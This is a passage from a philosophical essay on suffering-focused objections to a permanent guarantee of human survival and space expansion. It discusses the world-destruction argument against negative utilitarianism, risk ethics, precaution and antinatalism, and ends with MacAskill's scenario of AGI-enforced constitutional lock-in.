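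Uncertainty about whether survival would increase or reduce suffering weakens the objection to a survival guarantee. An opponent has to claim that survival would probably increase suffering, or that the possible increase is large enough to outweigh the cases in which survival doesn't increase it. The more likely result need not decide the matter, because the amounts of suffering also count. If survival had a 60 per cent chance of adding 10 units of suffering and a 40 per cent chance of preventing 20, it would prevent 2 units on average, since 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2.

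The same doubt gives suffering-focused people no positive reason to sign. Someone who has no idea whether survival raises or lowers suffering should, as far as suffering goes, be indifferent to the guarantee. Focusing on the worst case does not help them decide much either, because a galaxy full of misery is possible whether humans or something else settles it. Their vote would then depend on other considerations, such as how much people alive today want humanity to continue, or whether it is wise to make any promise permanent before learning more.

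Not knowing whether human extinction would increase or decrease suffering affects where someone who wants to reduce suffering should put their effort. DiGiovanni suggests working on how future beings will live if they exist, rather than on making extinction more or less likely, and Tomasik gives similar advice. A rule that stopped people from creating suffering minds would be useful in any future that humans controlled, and would not set back suffering-focused people's goals if humanity died out.

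## Does rejecting the guarantee mean favouring the destruction of humanity?

Most reasons for rejecting a guarantee of human survival do not imply favouring the destruction of humanity, though people who reject it because of suffering can expect to be accused of wanting everyone dead. Philosophers have made a version of this charge against negative utilitarians since the 1950s, and in one imagined case a strict absolute negative utilitarian does have to favour destroying humanity.

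### Four claims about extinction

The charge runs together four claims that need very different support.

| Claim | What someone has to believe to accept it |
|---|---|
| A world without sentient beings would contain less that is bad | That nothing bad can happen to anyone where nobody exists |
| There is no duty to prevent extinction at any cost | That at least one possible cost would be too high |
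| Voluntary extinction would be permissible | That people may all choose not to have children |
| Killing everyone would be permissible | That it would lead to the best available outcome, and that outcomes alone decide what is right |

Bostrom could agree that an empty world contains less that is bad, but would add that it also contains nothing good. Someone who concludes that an empty world would be better must also believe that the bad outweighs the good, or that the good does not count. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom Knutsson quotes, takes the extreme position that "nothing can be better than an empty world".

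Even Fehige's claim is only about which outcome is better. Most people think it is better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse, but they do not think a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and give her organs to five patients. Moving from "this outcome would be best" to "someone may kill to bring it about" requires the further premise that an act is right whenever no other act would have better results. Act-utilitarians accept that premise, whether they count happiness or only suffering, but many suffering-focused people reject it.

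A person can refuse a survival guarantee without favouring the destruction of humanity. Suppose that everyone freely decided not to have children. A government bound by the guarantee would have to intervene, and if persuasion failed, it might have to force people to have them. Someone could think humanity was making a terrible mistake, or even doing wrong, and still believe that no government may force people to have children. That person would refuse the guarantee while hoping that humanity lasts forever.

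Someone who refuses the guarantee can still want to prevent a pandemic that threatens extinction, because it would kill people who want to live. Knutsson thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, or should not spend resources on keeping the species going, but he rejects violence. People can also leave the value of survival open without committing themselves to an opinion about killing. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks how far humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, and mentions the worry that people may treat artificial minds as badly as they treat animals.

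### The ruler who could end all suffering

Popper suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with a story about a ruler who can end all human life instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Killing them all would prevent that suffering, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering must do it. Yet such an act would plainly be wicked, and Smart concludes that a theory that demands it is unconvincing.

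The story would work even if everyone's remaining years were delightful except for one toothache each. Smart applies the same reasoning to single murders. If only suffering counts, a painless killing benefits the victim, and friends who mourn out of sympathy are mistaken. He thinks utilitarians who count happiness have a better answer, because they can point to the enjoyment that the killing would prevent.

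Popper had a defence. As Ord notes, he was proposing practical principles for public policy, and he listed the reduction of suffering alongside two others: tolerate the tolerant, and resist tyranny. A ruler who killed everyone would presumably violate both. Smart answers that these principles are not independent of the concern with suffering, since tyranny is wrong largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and killing everyone would prevent any later misery. He adds that anyone who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would let it override the other two.

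That answer works against someone who treats minimising suffering as the foundation of all morality, but Smart gives little reason to think Popper did. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later essay, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that readers should be charitable and not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in this sense. The argument that made negative utilitarianism notorious may therefore have started as a reply to a view that Popper, its supposed author, did not hold.

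*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) recounts that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument in 1955, against his own views. Hedenius believed that some evils, such as a child's being slowly tormented to death, are so terrible that no amount of good can outweigh them, and that people ought to do whatever has the best results. Together these beliefs seemed to imply that humanity should end, which he called insane. He tried several ways to avoid this conclusion and admitted that none fully convinced him.

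The argument applies only to views that rank extinction above the future humanity would otherwise have. In the example with three futures, someone who set k at 50 would want the ruler to do nothing. The argument also depends on the premise that outcomes alone determine what is right.

### Killing everyone and replacing them

Smart's remedy was to count happiness as well as suffering. Knutsson replies that this leads to a conclusion at least as bad. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps digital ones, whose total happiness minus suffering would be slightly greater. A classical utilitarian who judges acts by their results would have to call this right. Knutsson quotes Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that the replacement argument had led many philosophers to reject total utilitarianism. Knutsson says that academic writers have barely mentioned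 it since then but have kept repeating the argument against negative utilitarianism.

The two theories can favour different options, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that humanity, left alone, would have 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, that its replacements would have 1,100 of happiness and 50 of suffering, and that these are the only two options.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
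|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alone | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 1,100 | 50 | 1,050 |

The classical utilitarian must choose replacement. The absolute negative utilitarian must reject it because it would multiply suffering by five, and anyone with a negative-leaning view who sets k above 2.5 must reject it too. So a classical utilitarian must sometimes favour killing everyone when an absolute negative utilitarian must oppose it.

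A pessimistic classical utilitarian can reach Smart's conclusion without any replacements. J. J. C. Smart thought this required a pessimism like Schopenhauer's, on which sentient beings are nearly always more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that it would be enough for total well-being over the whole future to be negative, even if everyone alive now were happy.

Knutsson claims only that someone choosing between the two theories cannot cite the ruler's story as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. The comparison gives no reason to accept negative utilitarianism, and someone might reasonably reject both theories.

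### Are the two theories equally exposed?

A defender of classical utilitarianism might say that replacement at least leaves the world full of happy beings. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has warmly described such a future as a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and has asked why people would not step down for beings who could live far better lives. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful handover in mind. But describing how good the new beings' lives would be could make killing the old ones seem less terrible. Knutsson thinks a negative utilitarian can do the same by describing the torture that future victims would be spared.

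He adds that little would be lost, because sentient beings on Earth mostly fare badly. His evidence includes two experts' ratings of farm animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10. Caged hens scored −8 and −7, while cattle raised for beef scored 6 and 2. But this argument does not distinguish the theories, because a classical utilitarian also has to think that an empty Earth would be better if total welfare on Earth is negative and will stay so.

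Knutsson's best argument compares the reasons for killing. People sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down a dying animal, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create extra happiness. This difference favours the negative utilitarian, but the killings in these examples are easier to justify than the one they are supposed to support. The attacker threatens others and the animal is better off, whereas the ruler would kill billions of people who threaten nobody and want to go on living.

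Carl Shulman made another objection in an online discussion of Knutsson's paper. He says he is more sympathetic to consequentialism than most people but is not a utilitarian. He rejects replacement because he also gives weight to contractarian ideas, on which morality is roughly the terms people could agree to live by. He thinks it would be absurdly single-minded not to leave at least one of the billions of available galaxies to the people who already exist. He argues that negative utilitarianism is further from what everyone else values, because it treats no part of any life as good in itself, even when the person living that life treasures it. He concludes that other people have even more reason to keep its followers from gaining unaccountable power.

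Knutsson answered with the case of a ruler so powerful that other people's wishes make no practical difference. Both kinds of utilitarian normally have strong strategic reasons to cooperate with people who disagree with them, but this ruler might have none. Knutsson also pointed out that a theory of right action applies to everybody, including a dictator who has never heard of it. Saying that sensible utilitarians would hold back is therefore no defence, because the theory would still count the dictator's act as right. In his paper, he makes the same objection to utilitarians who say that a good person would cultivate habits that rule out mass killing.

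Shulman and Knutsson partly answer different questions. Knutsson asks which acts are right under each theory in an imagined case, and he seems right that classical utilitarianism does no better there. A strict classical utilitarian could not even set aside Shulman's one galaxy, because at Bostrom's cautious figure of 10 billion people per star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could hold 10²¹ people, more than a hundred billion times the present population. Shulman asks how widely a theory's aims conflict with other people's. He seems right that the conflict is wide for absolute negative utilitarianism, since nearly everyone thinks that some of their own life is good. His point is much weaker against negative-leaning and lexical threshold views, on which that good also counts.

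### A rule against killing

The simplest way to oppose the ruler is to hold that killing people who threaten nobody is wrong even when it would lead to a better outcome. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint. Mayerfeld's view, which includes both a duty to relieve suffering and a human right to life, contains a constraint of this kind, and so does Ohlsson's principle. Someone who holds such a view can think that an empty world would be better than this one and also that the ruler's act would be murder on the largest possible scale.

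Hedenius considered and rejected a similar idea, a special norm that humanity's existence is holy, so that nobody may end it even if more evil than good would disappear. He complained that this cuts off the reasoning at its most sensitive point without giving any reason. The complaint is fair when the norm exists only to block one embarrassing conclusion, but it is much weaker against a general rule about killing, which people accept for other reasons and which also forbids the surgeon from killing the visitor.

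Many people who accept moral constraints think it is permissible to break them when enough is at stake, for instance by killing one person to save a million. If suffering can matter as much as suffering-focused writers say, and a future in space could contain as much of it as they fear, the stakes might seem high enough to override almost any rule. A suffering-focused person can reply that the rule against killing has no exceptions, or that none could apply to killing everyone. Otherwise they must admit that some imaginable catastrophe would justify killing everyone. Anyone who believes in vast future happiness and holds a rule with exceptions has to make the same choice about replacement.

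Adding other values to a theory does not solve the problem unless one of them counts against killing. Knutsson imagines someone who cares about wellbeing, beauty and courage. Under that person's theory, they should replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one if they could do so bravely.

### What pessimism implies

Another answer is to accept a dark view of human life but deny that it supports ending human life. Replying to Hedenius in *The consequences of pessimism*, Bergström (1978) distinguished several beliefs that are called pessimism.

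One kind of pessimist believes that human history as a whole, past and future together, contains more evil than good. Suppose the past is worth −100 and the future will be worth 20. The pessimist is right, since the total is −80, but ending humanity today would leave it at −100. Nobody can undo the past, and we cannot tell from the value of the whole whether the future will be good or bad.

Another belief is that the future will contain more evil than good. Bergström finds this about as plausible, perhaps more so. It still does not follow that anyone should end humanity, because people may be able to bring about a good future instead, and if they can, they should.

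Hedenius wondered what "can" meant here, and Knutsson asked Bergström about it in a 2019 interview. Bergström explained that people could together do something that would make the future good, although they would not in fact do it. He agreed that no individual could do it alone. Bergström said Hedenius should have replied that he personally could not make the future good, in which case his beliefs still led to the conclusion he dreaded. So Bergström's reply works for the question of what humanity as a whole should do, but not for the case of Smart's ruler, who acts alone.

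The most extreme kind of pessimist believes that nearly every human life is not worth living and that nobody can change this. Bergström finds this much less believable. He thinks it would seem to imply that humanity should end, but only for someone who also holds two other beliefs. One is that people should always do what has the best results. The other is that humanity's existence does not benefit anyone else enough to compensate, and cannot be made to. Even then, he says, there may be an important moral difference between a generation having no children and someone killing that generation. If death is a great evil for the person who dies, the pessimist's argument might support only childlessness, and justifying killing would require a further assumption.

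Some people think humanity must not end, even through people choosing to stop having children. Bergström held this view as a student. He later gave up utilitarianism for a view close to that of W. D. Ross, who believed we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, that do not all derive from producing good results. Bergström now describes his morality as similar to common sense, and someone with that outlook can condemn the ruler without first working out whether the future will be good.

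### Adding autonomy to negative utilitarianism

Some negative utilitarians have tried to change the theory so that it no longer favours killing. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) starts from the need not to suffer and the need to direct one's own life. He treats the frustration of either need as bad in itself, so taking away someone's control over their life is bad even if it causes no pain. Like an absolute negative utilitarian, he gives happiness no weight.

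Häyry then sets out what duties people have when someone's basic needs are frustrated. If the person accepts the frustration, nobody has a duty to act. If the person does not accept it but can put it right alone, doing so is prudent and not a moral duty. If the person needs help, others have a provisional duty to give it, which stands unless helping would frustrate someone else's basic needs. In that case there is no automatic answer, and people have to settle the matter by a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the harm on each side.

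In the case of Smart's ruler, the procedure ends almost at once because humanity accepts the suffering its continued existence brings, so there is no duty to end that existence. People who disagree may decide for themselves but not for others. If everyone chose to let the species die out, Häyry thinks the choice would be rational, though still not a duty. He reserves the right to argue for that choice, but not to force it on anyone. His later *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* likewise supports only voluntary extinction. He would presumably also object to a permanent survival guarantee, since it would overrule a unanimous choice to die out by the people it was meant to protect.

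The step in which humanity "accepts" its suffering is the weakest part of the argument. Humanity is not a single person, and a child who dies in agony has not accepted that suffering. Häyry recognises this problem when he discusses having children. He argues that parents' wishes conflict with the needs of the children they would create, and that this gives people a strong provisional duty not to reproduce, but he leaves the final verdict to the wider inquiry. If that conflict arises whenever someone has a child, it is hard to see how humanity can continue on a purely voluntary basis. This difficulty weakens the case for having children, but it does not weaken the rule against killing people who already exist.

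In *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, Karim Akerma argues that the reform is unnecessary because suffering has never meant only physical pain. He says people and many animals also suffer when they lose control of their lives, as a cow does when a farmer takes away her calf, so a theory that counts suffering already counts violations of autonomy. He accuses Häyry of attacking a straw man, which seems unfair because Häyry's version of the older theory covers anguish as well as pain.

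Akerma also accepts that a violation does no harm if it causes no suffering. He imagines that he is stranded on an island and has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. If someone ended his life instantly and no one ever found out, he says, no harm would come to him. By the same reasoning, a sudden end to the whole human race would harm nobody, and would be less reprehensible than killing one person in a robbery, because that killing leaves a frightened society behind. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive" but trusts the reasoning more than the intuition, because he thinks intuitions are moral commonplaces that change over time. He says he would not act on it himself, partly for fear that the attempt might fail.

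Akerma's example undermines his claim that Häyry's reform is unnecessary. Most people think the killer on the island wrongs the diarist, even if no one ever feels anything about it. Häyry can agree, because on his theory overriding someone's will is bad even when it goes unnoticed, but Akerma can't. The two theories have the same implications for nearly every real killing, because real killings cause fear and grief, but they have different implications for the ruler.

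The two largely agree on how humanity might end. Leaving thought experiments aside, Akerma thinks that if people decided on extinction, they would have to do so by agreeing not to have children. He opposes forcing anyone to remain childless, because that would cause immense suffering to people who long to be parents. He also mentions, as a weak argument for keeping humanity going, that aliens might feel lonely if they learned that it had chosen to die out.

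## Can the objection stand without negative utilitarianism?

Smart's ruler is a problem for people who judge every act by how much suffering it leads to, but someone can object to guaranteed expansion without judging acts that way. For example, storing explosives carelessly in a block of flats is wrong even if they never go off, because whoever put them there had no good enough reason to endanger the neighbours. Two recent arguments apply this ordinary reasoning about danger to the far future. Simon Knutsson asks who would bear the risks of expansion and what they would be risking their lives for. Caleb Peppiatt asks why anyone should take an irreversible step that could wait.

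### Pure benefits

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) draws on the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy about when people may expose others to danger, rather than on a general theory such as utilitarianism. Writers in this field hold that creating a risk always counts morally against an action. Some, such as Sven Ove Hansson, speak of a right not to be put at risk, which strong enough reasons can override. Knutsson does not rely on rights, but he holds that larger benefits to other people are not enough to justify a risk of extreme suffering for someone who has not agreed to it.

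An old hermit who goes swimming for pleasure may drown, but he chose the risk, he gets the enjoyment, and his death would affect nobody else. It would be much worse to risk a stranger's life to make a fortune for oneself, because the stranger did not agree to the risk and would get none of the money.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on its purpose. Knutsson defines a pure benefit as one that does not reduce anything bad. Suppose you find an injured person who will be in chronic pain unless a doctor treats them soon. You may drive to the hospital less cautiously than usual, although this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. You may not put pedestrians in the same danger merely to make a passenger's pleasure more intense, which would be a pure benefit.

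The argument therefore doesn't need negative utilitarianism. A person can believe that pleasure matters as much as an equal amount of pain when comparing two outcomes, and still think the driver may not endanger pedestrians to produce pleasure. Knutsson says his analysis doesn't simply apply his own doubts about the value of happiness.

The principle is harder to test than the driving example suggests. People who drive to picnics put pedestrians at slight risk for fun. Knutsson notes that entertainment may also relieve boredom, so it need not be a pure benefit. But if a picnic counts as relief, people who already exist can seldom give one another a pure benefit, and everyday judgements about danger provide little evidence about what pure benefits can justify. Pedestrians also go on picnics, so they share the advantages of living where people may drive for fun. The principle is most plausible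 when the possible harm is terrible and those who might suffer it get nothing in return. It would be doubtful as a ban on every such risk, but Knutsson claims only that these risks are especially problematic.

### Victims who never had a chance of happiness

Supporters of expansion hope to create vast numbers of happy beings who would otherwise not exist, and such happiness plausibly counts as a pure benefit. Knutsson would be content to leave space empty, but he also asks people who disagree to consider who would bear the risk.

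Some of the suffering would fall on people alive now or soon, who might die in the attempt and would not live to see the galaxy settled. Some of them would surely refuse if asked. Beings in the far future cannot consent. Knutsson thinks their suffering might be more intense than anything possible today, for instance because someone had created minds with a greater capacity to suffer.

He also argues that gambling on expansion differs from gambling on an operation, because the individuals who would suffer are not the ones who would have benefited. Suppose, with invented odds, that expansion has a 90 per cent chance of producing a happy galaxy and a 10 per cent chance of producing a miserable one. Many patients would accept an operation with those odds of success, and the patient who might die is the same person who might recover. The two galaxies, however, would have such different histories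 that different individuals would live in them. Those in the miserable galaxy never had a 90 per cent chance of happiness, because they would not have existed if things had gone well.

People disagree about whether it matters who gets the benefits. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 article in *The Monist*, gives an example that helps to show why. Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk. Each would rather have a small benefit for certain than accept a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of a large one. But each also prefers a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. A government must choose between two policies, and three things might happen.

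| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy: Bob | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy: Bob | Small | Small | Nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer their own prospects under the first policy. But whatever happens, the two policies provide the same benefits, sometimes to different people. Someone who starts from each person's own prospects therefore has a reason to choose the first policy, while someone who cares only about how many people get each benefit does not. Knutsson's point about the two galaxies will mostly persuade people who think about risk in terms of each person's prospects.

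Taken alone, his point would also count against nearly any large decision, because such decisions affect who meets whom and which children are born. A few centuries after a country builds railways, the people living with any bad results will seldom be those who would have enjoyed the good ones, but nobody concludes that building railways is wrong. Knutsson can answer that railways relieve hardship and that filling an empty galaxy with happy people does not. Supporters of expansion can reply that it would also serve other purposes, such as providing a refuge from disaster or rescuing animals on other planets. If they are right, expansion would not be only for pure benefits, though its victims would still not have consented.

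Some supporters care less about happy individuals than about scientific progress or the flourishing of civilisation. Knutsson compares them with people who accept the misery and death of innocent victims for national glory, and thinks it would be hard to explain why the glory of humanity is a better excuse. He is also wary when people pursue a grand future to give their own lives meaning, since they make the decision and get the benefit while others face the danger. He does not object to every effort to create a happy future. Someone who promoted global stability for that purpose might also do a great deal to prevent extreme suffering.

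### Which measures against extinction would pass?

Knutsson's answer about extinction depends on why it is supposed to be bad. An extinction that killed billions of people against their will would be billions of personal disasters, and he thinks people should treat it roughly as they would any other mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million, but he doesn't think the end of the species is a further moral concern in itself. Anyone who thinks it is has to explain why the extinction of an insect or plant species matters less, and how much agony people may risk to keep a species going. Anyone who mainly regrets the happy people who would never be born faces the same objections as a supporter of expansion.

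He also thinks there is something selfish about a group securing its own survival by putting later generations at greater risk. He concludes that people should generally limit measures against extinction to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of vast suffering. His examples include moral improvement, the prevention of great wars, and AI safety mechanisms that also reduce s-risks.

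A strict version of this rule would be hard to accept. Suppose scientists could stop a virus that would otherwise kill everyone. They should surely stop it, even though humans might then one day fill space with suffering minds. The drive to the hospital helps explain why, since preventing a grave harm can justify some added danger to others. Knutsson's word "generally" allows this exception. The rule is more persuasive for measures that save few people now alive. A shelter that kept a few thousand people alive while billions died would be valuable to the people inside, but supporters would mostly want it for the sake of generations that might follow. On Knutsson's view, those generations' happiness is a poor reason to risk extreme suffering.

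The rule is also difficult to apply when nobody knows whether something worse would replace humanity. In *Work in progress*, Knutsson describes a paper in which he defends a more modest view that avoids much of this difficulty. The view is that it is plausibly permissible to argue for spending less on space colonisation than people do now, and more on preventing violence. Even someone who would welcome happy people settling the galaxy could agree with that.

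### Steps that nobody can take back

Knutsson's argument would apply to a dangerous settlement even if people could later dismantle it. Peppiatt's precautionary argument in *The Case Against The Stars* is about irreversible steps. He argues that people ought not to do something now if it meets four conditions:

1. It is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
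3. People cannot reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
4. They can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

He thinks sending microbes to other stars, founding self-sufficient colonies, and creating vast biological and digital populations all meet these conditions. He intends the argument to work even for someone who accepts nearly everything supporters of expansion believe, so he cannot assume that only suffering matters.

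Spreading microbes is the clearest example of an irreversible act, because nobody could collect them once they had spread across a distant planet. The inhabitants of a colony around another star could in principle abandon it, but people on Earth could hardly force them to leave. Someone could switch off a population of digital minds, but this might be mass killing if those minds wanted to go on existing.

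Peppiatt counts a risk as non-negligible if its probability is reliably above zero, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. Soryl and Sandberg warn that seeding planets risks astronomical suffering if sentient life evolves there, so seeding them with microbes seems to meet this condition. But almost any act might have some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, points out that a ban on imposing any risk of catastrophic harm, however improbable, would rule out driving, flying and invasive surgery. Peppiatt's argument avoids this result because it requires all four conditions to hold, and they do not all hold for surgery, since a patient who needs an operation cannot put it off for a century.

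Nobody knows how to steer evolution on another planet for billions of years to prevent suffering. Preventing tyranny or the abuse of digital minds in distant colonies would depend on institutions and AI systems that do not yet exist. Peppiatt wants people to demonstrate robust constraints on suffering before they start expanding into space, whereas an optimist may expect an advanced civilisation to be kind.

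### Can expansion wait?

On Bostrom's estimate, waiting a thousand years to settle the supercluster would lose about 10³⁹ potential lives, but this isn't a decisive objection to Peppiatt's claim that expansion can wait. As Bostrom's own case for putting care before speed implies, the loss is proportionally tiny, because a thousand years is a millionth of the billion years that settlement might last. Some galaxies would move out of reach for good during the delay, but a thousand years is also short compared with the timescale on which that happens.

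A supporter of expansion can calculate how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of misery to be worthwhile. Suppose that a miserable galaxy would be as bad as a happy one would be good. Replacing the miserable galaxy with the happy one would then gain twice the happy galaxy's value. If nothing else changed, a delay that lost a millionth of a happy galaxy's value would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of misery by at least one in two million. Someone who gave suffering more weight would accept a smaller reduction.

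However, humanity might die out while it waits. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent per century, and only settling other stars could remove it, a thousand-year delay would carry about a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That expected loss is ten thousand times the loss from the delay itself, and waiting would have to reduce the chance of misery by about half a percentage point to make up for it. The thesis *Essays in space ethics* argues that because life on Earth will eventually end, people have compelling reasons to use microbes to safeguard it elsewhere. But Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so this reason alone does not make the task urgent, and the thesis lists the spread of suffering among the major objections.

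The effects of waiting also depend on who waits. If everyone waited, people could settle the galaxy later under better conditions, but if only careful countries waited, careless ones might settle it first and the careful ones might never be able to. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects probes carrying microbes to become affordable very soon, and not only for major space powers such as the United States. A careful country would gain nothing by launching such probes first, because that would not stop anyone else from launching. It might gain something by founding the first colonies, since early settlers could keep others out. Peppiatt's argument therefore supports an agreement that everyone wait more strongly than it supports one country waiting alone.

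Such an agreement might never end. Another century of delay would reduce the possible benefit by only a ten-millionth, so each generation could reasonably decide to wait longer. If every generation did so, humanity would eventually lose all of the benefit. The same would happen if people demanded proof that no colony would ever cause great suffering, since nobody could provide it. Peppiatt's fourth condition would then fail, because people would have given up expansion instead of postponing it.

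One remedy is to keep waiting only while another century is likely to improve safety by enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. On the figures above, leaving extinction aside, people would go ahead once they expected another century to reduce the chance of misery by less than one in twenty million. Someone with a lexical view would reject this rule, but a supporter of expansion could accept it, and Peppiatt's argument would still give that supporter a reason to wait now.

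### Why the solar system is different

Peppiatt leaves settlement within the solar system out of his argument because he thinks people may be able to govern it more reliably. If a base on Mars depends on supplies from Earth, people can close it and bring the crew home. Inspectors could visit, although the journey would take months. A nearby settlement might also protect humanity during a long wait, which would weaken the objection that people could die out before they reached the stars.

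One difficulty with this defence is that a refuge would have to survive without help from Earth, and a colony that could do that might eventually build its own starships. The irreversible steps Peppiatt opposes include establishing independent colonies capable of further expansion. They also include creating vast digital populations, which people could do without leaving the solar system. Exempting settlements that remain under effective common government would be more consistent than exempting everything near the Sun.

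### Don't parents impose risks too?

Every parent creates someone who cannot consent and who might suffer terribly. If that is enough to make expansion wrong, it may make having children wrong too. Antinatalists, who believe it is wrong to bring people into existence, accept this conclusion. Most people do not, so an argument against expansion will be much less persuasive if it depends on antinatalism.

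Magnusson examines three principles that might condemn procreation because it risks catastrophic harm, meaning harm so bad that one might doubt whether the victim's life is worthwhile. A ban on imposing such harm when it is highly probable, as in Russian roulette, would allow most people to have children, because parents can usually judge from their society and their own ability to look after a child that a catastrophic life is unlikely. A ban on imposing the risk at any probability would forbid driving and flying as well as procreation.

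Magnusson thinks antinatalists do best with the remaining principle. It forbids imposing a risk of catastrophic harm on someone without consent unless doing so is necessary for that person's essential interests, such as staying alive or avoiding extreme pain. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation to save an unconscious patient but not to improve the patient's looks. Being brought into existence seems more like the cosmetic operation, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Even a tiny risk needs a justification. Magnusson gives the example of a button with a one in ten billion chance of giving a stranger a major electric shock, which it would be wrong to press for no good reason. *Dicing with life*, a thesis at the University of Southampton, accepts the result and argues that almost all procreation is immoral because of the risk to the child.

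There are several ways to resist the objection. According to Woolfe (2022), Rivka Weinberg agrees that parents impose a risk on another person for their own benefit, but thinks they may do so under certain conditions. Weinberg also argues that young children have no right of consent, and that parents may expose them to some risks for the sake of pure benefits. *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket* (Visser, 2018) suggests the example of sending children to school, though school also protects them from ignorance and poverty. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Anti-natalism* argues that if creating people with miserable lives can harm them, creating people with happy lives can benefit them. Jeff McMahan thinks there is a moral reason to create well-off people, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create equally badly-off ones. He also thinks procreation is generally permissible.

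None of these replies shows that expansion is as acceptable as having a child. Magnusson's defence of ordinary parents relies on what they know about their society and on the care they can give. Nobody knows what life will be like around another star in ten thousand years, and the people who launch the ships will not be there to look after anyone. Peppiatt's argument also applies differently to the two cases. Having a child is irreversible and carries some risk, but a couple cannot wait centuries to do it.

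Knutsson's argument less easily distinguishes expansion into space from having children on Earth. He says that deciding not to have a child seems less like imposing a risk than having one does, although he doesn't rely on this. His worries about consent and pure benefits also apply to many births on Earth. If a colony were as safe as a well-run country is today, each new settler would face no more danger than a child born in such a country. To object to expansion in particular, Knutsson must also claim that settlers would face worse or less controllable dangers. He does argue that future suffering could be more intense.

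Knutsson could also appeal to the number of victims. If one life in 10,000 were catastrophic, 100 million births would produce 10,000 such lives, and 10³⁸ births would produce 10³⁴. But the number of good lives would grow in the same proportion. A supporter of expansion would ask why that doesn't matter, and they would be back to disputing how much happiness can outweigh suffering. Knutsson can refuse to make that comparison, but then population size does less to explain why expansion would be worse than ordinary procreation.

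Visser's case against colonisation relies mainly on the arguments of David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. On this view, it is always better never to exist than to live a life containing any harm. Visser calls extinction "the best possible future" and wants international law to prohibit colonisation because it could let humanity survive even after the Sun engulfs Earth. If Benatar is right, the conclusion about colonisation follows fairly easily, but the harder task is showing that ordinary births are wrong. Magnusson reports that most critics reject Benatar's main arguments, and regards arguments from risk as more promising because they need less controversial premises.

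### Precaution about extinction

Supporters of a survival guarantee can also appeal to precaution. Christian Munthe, whom Knutsson quotes, observes that precautionary measures always create some risks. If people avoided settling space for fear of astronomical suffering, humanity might remain on one planet, where a single disaster could kill everyone. Knutsson would count those deaths as a reason to prevent the disaster, but not the absence of the happy lives that would have followed. Someone who regards that absence as a catastrophe will think Knutsson has left out a risk that precaution should cover.

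Peppiatt's principle gives even someone who ignores that loss a reason against choosing extinction. Suppose everyone now alive considered dying out by having no more children. The decision would become irreversible once nobody could have children, and it might leave space to a civilisation that caused more suffering than humans would, with no humans left to prevent it. They could instead postpone the decision, because a later generation could still choose to die out. An absolute negative utilitarian would object that every extra generation brings more suffering, but if humanity stayed on Earth, that suffering would be small compared with what a worse civilisation might cause across a galaxy. The principle would therefore imply that people should postpone extinction as well as expansion, unless they could be confident that nothing worse would take humanity's place.

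## What does making the guarantee permanent change?

A promise can itself be irreversible. If the charter's signatories could repeal their clause after fifty years, a mistake in it might do only fifty years of damage. Under a permanent clause, people who later found that expansion was spreading misery across the galaxy would have no lawful way to stop it, and perhaps no practical way either.

### How a promise could outlast its makers

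In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill describes how a rule might last indefinitely. He assumes that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. In his example, a world government that wants to keep a constitution in force forever trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The government designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies may change as they learn, so the government sometimes reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

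Separate countries could do much the same by treaty if they could inspect one another's AI systems well enough to confirm that every military and police robot would obey it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) claim in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions built on AGI could pursue fixed values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

MacAskill thinks the forces that overturned past regimes could weaken at about the same time. One of these forces is death, which a digital ruler could avoid. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another is that children reject their parents' beliefs, but people who could design the next generation's minds could also choose what it believed. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had invented nearly everything possible, and a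 world government would have no foreign rivals.

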